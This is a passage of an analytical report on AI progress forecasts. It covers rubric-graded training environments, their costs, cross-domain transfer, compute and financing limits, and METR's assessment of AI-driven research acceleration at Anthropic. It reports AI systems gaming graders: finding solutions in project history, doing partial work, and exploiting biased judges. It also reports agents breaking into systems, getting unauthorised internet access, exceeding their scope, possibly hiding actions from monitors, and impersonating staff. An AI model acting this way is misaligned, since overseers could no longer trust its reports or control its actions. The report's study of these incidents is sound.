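Suppose the task is a memo on whether a client may end a supply contract early. Two good lawyers might write very different memos, so comparing the text with a model answer won't work. Instead, a lawyer can write a marking scheme (researchers call it a rubric), with criteria such as "states the correct notice period" and "warns that the client may owe damages". A language model reads each memo and decides which criteria it meets. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *g*ₖ is 1 when the memo meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

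*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

The rest of the training round can stay the same, but the accuracy of the score now depends on how good the lawyer's criteria are and how well the grading model applies them.

A sales plan is harder to grade than a legal memo, which an experienced lawyer can judge the day it is written. Nobody knows whether a sales plan works until customers respond, which may take months, and the firm can't go back and try other plans on the same customers. An expert can write a marking scheme for sales plans, but it will reward plans that look good to an expert, whether or not they work.

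Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* compares the problem to training robots in simulation. Robots can learn to walk that way because the floor doesn't react to them, but hammering a nail is much harder to simulate accurately. Most white-collar jobs involve other people, who are even harder to simulate.

### Simulated firms and expert graders

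Developers try to make office work repeatable by building training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and graders. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), also from Surge AI, describes a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, such as customers and orders. The data company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer, Cirrus Sleep, whose employees have salaries, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*. Another environment contains a wrongful-death lawsuit with over 100 fictional documents.

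Experts write many of the marking schemes. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that a developer training a model to make slides might buy a copy of PowerPoint and a marking scheme written by management consultants and designers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that clinicians wrote 48,000 criteria for one medical benchmark, HealthBench.

Developers can also train a model to imitate recorded examples of good work from experts or a stronger model. This is useful when the model almost never succeeds by itself, or when nobody has a reliable grader, because one good example is enough to learn from.

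The best public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Item | Reported price |
| --- | --- |
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

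SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of the website copies. At $20,000 each, 300 would cost only $6 million. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality than price. One researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy copies of websites. Good experts were fairly easy to find, but it was hard to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't having a language model write the tasks. On difficulty, several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, and one suggested dropping tasks once it succeeds on about 70%.

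### The claim that today's algorithms are enough

Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made the boldest case for this approach in a May 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Douglas said the world was almost guaranteed to get "a drop-in white collar worker" within five years (by May 2030), and very likely within two (by May 2027). Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, misquoted this as "a drop in white-collar workers", which turned a claim about what AI will be able to do into a claim about job losses.

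They expected this even if research on algorithms stalled. Their argument has three premises. Reinforcement learning can reach expert level wherever it gets good feedback, as it already had in competitive programming and mathematics. Developers can collect suitable data on white-collar tasks fairly easily. And salaries are so large that collecting the data is worthwhile, even if, in Bricken's words, "you need to hand spoon every single task to the model".

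The premise about salaries is the safest, and the one about feedback has held up well for software. Douglas predicted in the same interview that by May 2026 agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work. METR's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 roughly supports this prediction, though only at 50% reliability. But he also considered agents' problems with operating a computer temporary, and in mid-2026 the best agent still completed only about a fifth of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

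The evidence for office work in general is mixed. Understanding AI reports that the best score on GDPval has risen from 47.6% to over 85% in about a year, so models can learn to produce professional documents. Training on the simulated support organisation, with a single pass through the data, raised a model's pass rate on new tasks there from 25% to 37%, but the model still failed most of them.

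The weakest part of the claim is Douglas's qualifier, "the right kinds of data". If AI still can't do a lawyer's job in 2030, a defender can say the data weren't right. The claim is testable only if someone says in advance what data would be enough. For a sales plan, those data would have to include what customers did.

Patel also objected that developers might need a custom environment for every skill, which could mean "a decade of grinding through these sub-skills". Douglas answered that developers face a trade-off between spending money on people who design better feedback and spending it on computing power for more attempts.

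Developers have since started using agents to build the environments. The Chinese company Xiaomi says in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that its agents have produced thousands of environments by generating the files, filling the databases and repairing inconsistencies. Training on machine-made environments seems to help a little. In *AgentMercury* (2026), it improved the larger of two models in all eight areas of business work tested, by 0.2 to 5.9 points. The smaller model improved in seven areas, but its score fell from 9.2 to 5.6 in the eighth. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept only about 2,000 tasks after filtering. Training on those raised scores on two outside tests of tool use by 8 and 10 points.

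### Does training in one field help in another?

If skills carry over from gradable work to other work, developers need far fewer environments. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model seems to have carried over working habits from the office tasks. After training, it ran a formal test in 73% of its repair attempts, up from 38%. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, found that it also kept better track of its goals.

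This is encouraging, since a lawyer also has to check her work and remember what the client asked for. But the result comes from a single training run by a data vendor. The model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may have come from copying. Most importantly, a program graded both the office tasks and the software repairs, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to work that is hard to grade, which the forecasts most depend on.

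Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the more relevant case in *Where and What to Reward?*, training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another trained on open-ended conversation, with its answers scored by a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The table also includes a result from *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), in which training on a simple game called BabyAI made a model much worse at using a simulated web shop.

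| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office tasks, checked by a program | Software repairs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | Programming exercises | 58.5% | 82.9% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | Open-ended conversation | 4.3% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | Open-ended conversation | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | Mathematics | 71.6% | 79.2% |
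| A simple game | A simulated web shop | 28.6 | 10.3 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap, since an earlier model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3% on conversation. The model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, which reached 79.8%.

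These models were small, and the language model that judged their conversations may have favoured models trained to score well with a similar judge. Chatting well is also very different from writing a good contract. Still, the results suggest that developers will have to train models directly on hard-to-grade work instead of waiting for progress in code to improve their performance on it.

Other experiments show that transfer is unpredictable. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics often made models worse at coding, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents' scores in unfamiliar environments fell during training while their scores in familiar ones rose. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Training in other fields improved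 models at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, but models mostly needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles and work with tables. By that reasoning, legal knowledge should be fairly easy to bring out through training in other fields, because so much law is public, but knowledge of an insurance office's private routines should not be.

Even Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a data company that sells this kind of training, was cautious, saying there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

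### Satisfying the grader instead of the client

Reward hacking, which METR had to look for in its tests, does more harm during training, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Some models, for example, looked up the finished solution in a project's later history. In the office experiment, Mehta and colleagues first rewarded the early parts of an attempt, but stopped when the model learned to do those parts well without finishing the job.

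When a language model does the grading, its biases become part of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias might favour long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to meet the requirements. Training increases whichever part is easiest to increase.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent progress is real. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to grade the answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, three much stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. On the medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak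 grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In others, it only mentioned the right topic. A legal memo could likewise get credit for discussing the notice period even if it gave the wrong number of days.

A better grader can't fix a marking scheme that leaves something out. Even when a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the marking scheme preferred its answers, while judges without the scheme preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer and less accurate. Researchers are trying several remedies. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the schemes before training. The experiments so far give little reason to think the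 problem will go away entirely.

In an office, this kind of training can make mistakes harder to spot. Take the analyst from the reliability example, whose firm pays $40 for each AI-written report and its check, $240 for a rewrite and $2,000 for each bad report that slips through. With a 50% success rate and a check that catches four bad reports out of five, the average cost was $336. Suppose training raises the success rate to 70%, but the remaining bad reports look so polished that the check catches only two out of five. The average cost is then

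$40 + 0.12 × $240 + 0.18 × $2,000 = $429.

The agent has improved by 20 percentage points, and the firm is worse off.

### What it would cost to cover one occupation

Suppose an occupation consists of 20 kinds of task, and a developer wants 100 versions of each. That makes 2,000 training tasks, slightly more than in the coding experiment. Suppose also the work uses five programs that the developer has to copy. The computing cost comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. That is $480 per task for each training run, or $2,400 per task if the developer uses it in five runs. Mechanize sells expensive environments, so it has a reason to make computing look costly by comparison.

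| Item | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tasks at $200–2,000 | $0.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Five software copies at $20,000–300,000 | $0.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Computing at $2,400 per task | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Total | $5.3 million | $10.3 million |

Even at $20,000 per task, a price rarely paid, the total would be about $46 million. Employers pay $6 billion a year for an occupation with 100,000 workers who earn $60,000 each, so Douglas and Bricken were right that the cost is trivial by comparison. Covering 300 such occupations at $10 million each would cost $3 billion, about a sixth of OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026.

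Building the tasks needn't take a decade either. If $2,000 per task buys 20 hours of an expert's time, 2,000 tasks for one occupation take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people. Developers can work on many occupations at once, though covering 300 would require 6,000 experts and enough good managers to check their work.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that 2,000 tasks are enough for an occupation. No published experiment shows how many it takes to reach the 95% reliability in the sample forecast, and training in the simulated support organisation got a model only to 37%. If an occupation needed a hundred times as many tasks, they would cost about $900 million at the higher task price, and the tasks for 300 occupations would cost over $260 billion. Transfer between fields could therefore save developers a lot of money, because they wouldn't have to pay again for skills that carry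 over.

None of these sums covers work like the sales plan, where the only trustworthy score comes from customers. The coding model learned from nearly 14,000 scored attempts. If a firm tested each sales plan for three months in a separate region, it would need nearly 14,000 regions to collect that many scores in one quarter.

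## Whether compute, money and power can sustain the pace

Everything behind AI's recent progress has taken a great deal of computing power, including training on thousands of scored attempts. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. Chip production is growing more slowly than that, so the leading developers can't keep up their pace indefinitely. Whether they have to slow down before or after 2028 matters for the forecasts.

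### What past progress used up

Developers use computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments that might improve training, and run finished models (inference). Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Better algorithms also drive progress by getting the same result from less compute.

The table's estimate for algorithms comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It measures how fast openly available models became cheaper to run at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other estimates are from Epoch AI, and the one for OpenAI comes from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

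| Input | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the largest language-model training runs | 5 times, since 2020 | 90% interval of 4–6 times |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4 times, 2023–2025 | Estimated from its data centres' power capacity |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5 times, since 2024 | About 6 times in 2023; further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant |
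| Efficiency of algorithms | 3.2 times | 90% interval of 1.5–6.8 times |

Progress in algorithms may depend on growth in compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study that broke down a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for changes that help at any scale. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms.

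A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute times efficiency. If a developer's compute grows *g* times a year and efficiency *e* times, a change in *g* to *g*′ changes the doubling time of the time horizon from *D* to

*D*′ = *D* × ln(*ge*) / ln(*g*′*e*).

With *g* = 4, *e* = 3.2 and *D* = 4 months, the doubling time lengthens to about five months if compute growth slows to 2.5 times a year, and to six months if progress in algorithms also slows by the same proportion.

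### When compute growth has to slow

The leading developers have been able to expand their compute faster than chip production has grown because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, they start with 20% in May 2026, quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, and use about 80% of the total within five years.

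If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, the two developers would be using 80% of it in about three years, or mid-2029. The limit could come sooner if Google, Meta and xAI grow equally fast. Together, the five developers probably used a little under half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so they would reach the limit in 2027 or 2028.

Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress. Epoch points out that even flat spending would keep adding chips for years, and that the chips would keep improving. Suppose the length of software tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time doubles every four months until the start of 2028, when compute growth slows to 2.5 times a year. The date for tasks that take a person a working year would move from April 2029 to between August and December 2029. The date for tasks that take a working month would stay close to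 February 2028.

A shortage of chips is a weak objection to forecasts for 2027 and a stronger one to forecasts for 2029 and 2030. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until the end of 2027, slightly slower than chip sales have grown.

### Spending, electricity, memory and export limits

*AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, July 2026). Epoch expected total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer take chips from others, quadrupling their compute every year would require total investment to more than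 double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would mean they could no longer pay for it out of their own earnings. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

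Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic pays for hardware that it couldn't buy outright. Investors lend up to $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, because it profits from each sale. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the rest.

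Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the size of the loan supports that. But the loans are safe only if Anthropic's revenue holds up, and Broadcom's guarantee just moves that risk to Broadcom. The first sign of trouble would be higher interest on the unbacked debt. Lenders pay out the loans over a little more than a year as the chips arrive, so a loss of confidence in early 2027 would mainly reduce the compute available in 2028.

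Developers can easily afford electricity but can't always get it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so even doubling the price of power would hardly change the total. Getting a large grid connection, permits and equipment takes time. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts at least ten in 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips it tracked would together draw just over ten gigawatts.

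Developers get around slow grid connections by using more and smaller sites. Anthropic's partners are building at five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each. Smaller sites work well for experiments and for running models, but splitting one large training run across several of them is harder. A power shortage would therefore first delay site openings and the largest training runs. Epoch expects the size of the largest data centres to return to the earlier trend in late 2027 or early 2028, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The largest runs of 2027 may therefore be smaller than the trend implies.

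Memory chips matter most for agents. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights and its stored record of the text so far, and an agent's record gets very long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, running one large open model, could produce about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth as many.

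Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. The blogger kenhuangus guesses that most business buyers won't see relief before late 2027 or 2028. Manufacturers have already responded. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once.

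A memory shortage would therefore slow the use of agents before it slowed gains in their capability, and it may already be doing so. Epoch found that in mid-2026 demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, and the price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. Forecasts that firms will hand most of their office work to agents by 2027 or 2028 depend on enough capacity being for sale at a price below wages.

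US export limits on advanced chips hold back Chinese developers far more than American ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Smuggling makes up some of the difference, and trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. If the limits were slowing Chinese progress, Chinese models should fall further behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that openly available models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed the leading closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. A wider gap would delay cheap copies of the best models without delaying the best models themselves.

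### Why cheaper tokens don't make hard tasks cheap

Reaching a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper, but running the best models is getting more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Over the same period, the price of running the best available models on those benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned at greater length. Epoch has published faster price falls, of 9- to 900-fold a year, but says its earlier work on these prices didn't account for reasoning models.

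The cost of a task is the number of tokens times the price per token, and agents use a lot of tokens. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford finding that agentic coding takes about 1,000 times as many as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. One reason is that an agent's model reads the record of its work again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, *n* steps require the model to read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) tokens.

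A model would read about 10 million tokens over a 100-step task and about a billion over a 1,000-step task, so ten times as many steps require about a hundred times as much reading. Developers reduce the cost by storing intermediate results and summarising the record, but long tasks still cost disproportionately more.

New models can also cost more per token. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost about 60% more to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it used fewer tokens.

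### An agent's cost and an engineer's wage

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He divided the cost of attempting a task as long as the agent's 50% time horizon by the task's length. His data come from a METR chart in which a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, because reaching the longer horizon took far more tokens.

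At a 50% success rate, an attempt is worth half of what the engineer would have cost.

| | 45-minute task | Two-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer's cost | $90 | $240 |
| Value of an attempt that succeeds half the time | $45 | $120 |
| GPT-5's cost per attempt | $10 | $240 |
| Left to pay for checking | $35 | Nothing, with a loss of $120 |

On the shorter task, GPT-5 saves money if the engineer can check its work in less than about 17 minutes. On the longer one, it loses money even if checking is free. But if the cost falls by 80–90% in a year, the two-hour attempt will cost $24–48, leaving enough to pay for more than half an hour of checking. At that rate, if checking takes 15 minutes, the agent breaks even five to seven months after it could first do the task. The same calculation gives 11 to 16 months for OpenAI's o3, which cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a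 half.

Ord suspected that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models, perhaps several times over, so the real delays may be shorter. The prices are also from 2025, but heavy use of agents is still expensive. OpenAI (2026) reported that by August 2026 its median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth over $7,000. By comparison, an engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI runs its own models for less than customers pay, so its researchers' usage doesn't show that other firms would find such spending worthwhile.

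### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Ord's worry about costs is part of a larger argument that AI progress will slow. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Reinforcement learning had recently produced much of the progress, partly because developers were using little compute for it at first and could increase that amount quickly. Ord thought they could use about ten times more before it matched the compute used in the first stage of training, and perhaps ten times more again after that. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as developers' total compute.

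He also thinks reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, using 100 times more compute on each answer raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the first gain. Developers therefore get much of their progress by letting models reason for longer, which they have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

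Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since. It also argues that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. Scoring about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, and the cost fell to about a third despite a higher price per token. If an agent's first success at a task costs $50,000, the fastest of these declines would cut the cost to $500 in two years. Epoch concedes that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

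Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that agents cost more partly because they now do larger tasks, just as a person costs more for an eight-hour task than for a one-hour one. The increase is a problem only if agents' costs grow faster than the wages for the same work. Ord's hourly figures account for task length, and he still found costs per hour rising, though he had data on only a few models.

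Epoch's reply is convincing about costs. A task that is too expensive when an agent first completes it should become affordable within a year or two, so the use that forecasts predict would be delayed by about that long. But falling prices for old abilities don't show that new ones will keep arriving at the same speed, so Ord's main prediction stands until there are data from 2027. He gave no figure for how much overall progress would slow, but a rise of less than ten points in the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027, compared with about 15 a year since 2024, would be good evidence for his view.

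### Pauses, and how far they move a forecast

Developers can also slow down on purpose, and in 2026 two of them briefly did. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the agents it monitors. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

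On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company agreed to limit how fast it would develop new models.

Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). By 17 November, Epoch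 had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own office work.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Epoch also reported three incidents in October in which agents from an outside evaluation probed its website and impersonated staff. These problems make further pauses quite likely.

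| Slowdown | Longest plausible delay |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in August | Half a month |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause in September | A third of a month |
| Monitoring that adds 20% to the compute agents use | A month and a half, once |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | A month and a half, for public access only |
| A six-month training pause by all leading developers | Three to six months |

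The monitoring delay is the time a developer's compute takes to grow by 20% when it quadruples every year. The delay for GPT-6.1 Astra runs from the start of October to Epoch's test of its successor. The first four estimates apply only to OpenAI. A forecast about the best AI from any developer changes less, because Anthropic and Google can continue their work while OpenAI waits.

If all AI developers paused for six months, chips would keep arriving, and developers would have about twice as much compute at the end as at the start. They could then make up the lost progress that comes from compute fairly soon. At the growth rates used above, slightly less than half of progress comes from algorithms, so if algorithm research also stopped, about three months of progress would be lost for good. A forecast due during the pause could slip by the full six months.

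Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. By these estimates, the pauses of 2026 were too short to excuse the forecast if it turns out to be wrong, though a six-month pause across the industry would be long enough to do so.

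## How much AI is speeding up AI research

A superhuman AI researcher could plausibly arrive in 2027 only if AI were already making AI research much faster. Most of the evidence is inside AI companies. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed estimate so far by outsiders with access to a company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Several forecasters then moved their dates earlier, although Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

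METR's estimate is about how fast a company's models gain capability. The labour speed-up, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, should be the larger number, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the experiment to run.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, counts of the code its teams produced, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and its own estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving. The researchers also held about 15 interviews. Zvi quotes the full list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic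 withheld a few items as too sensitive and, midway through the assessment, dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic's models were now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

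The main measurement METR could publish shows that Anthropic's own capabilities index began growing 1.9 times as fast, so the company made about as much progress in the year after October 2025 as it had previously made in two years.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. By METR's account, progress doubled while AI was mostly helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life" of such contributions.

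### How firm the doubling is

The published figures vary widely depending on what METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is the source for the last two rows of the table, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) is the source for the figure from Claude Haiku 5.5's model card.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
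| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3–3 |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| The index under other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the company sped up less than the 1.9 implies. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would distort the comparison and leave the 1.9 roughly right. Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is correct.

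The evidence also includes unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate. The public version of Epoch's index fits that argument, since it showed no clear further acceleration in 2026. Once Anthropic releases the new models, outsiders can check whether they are as far ahead as its internal scores suggest.

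METR also lists reasons it might be wrong. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

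The biggest problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, from the report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. Readers have only METR's word for the 80%, which makes it the weakest of the main numbers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

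METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Critics quoted by Mother Jones still doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

Some evidence suggests Anthropic wasn't exaggerating. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that November, and fast progress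 appeals to investors.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly this point. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with its mid-July models. In its share prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow, the company could have doubled its pace by METR's measure without reaching its own threshold.

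### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

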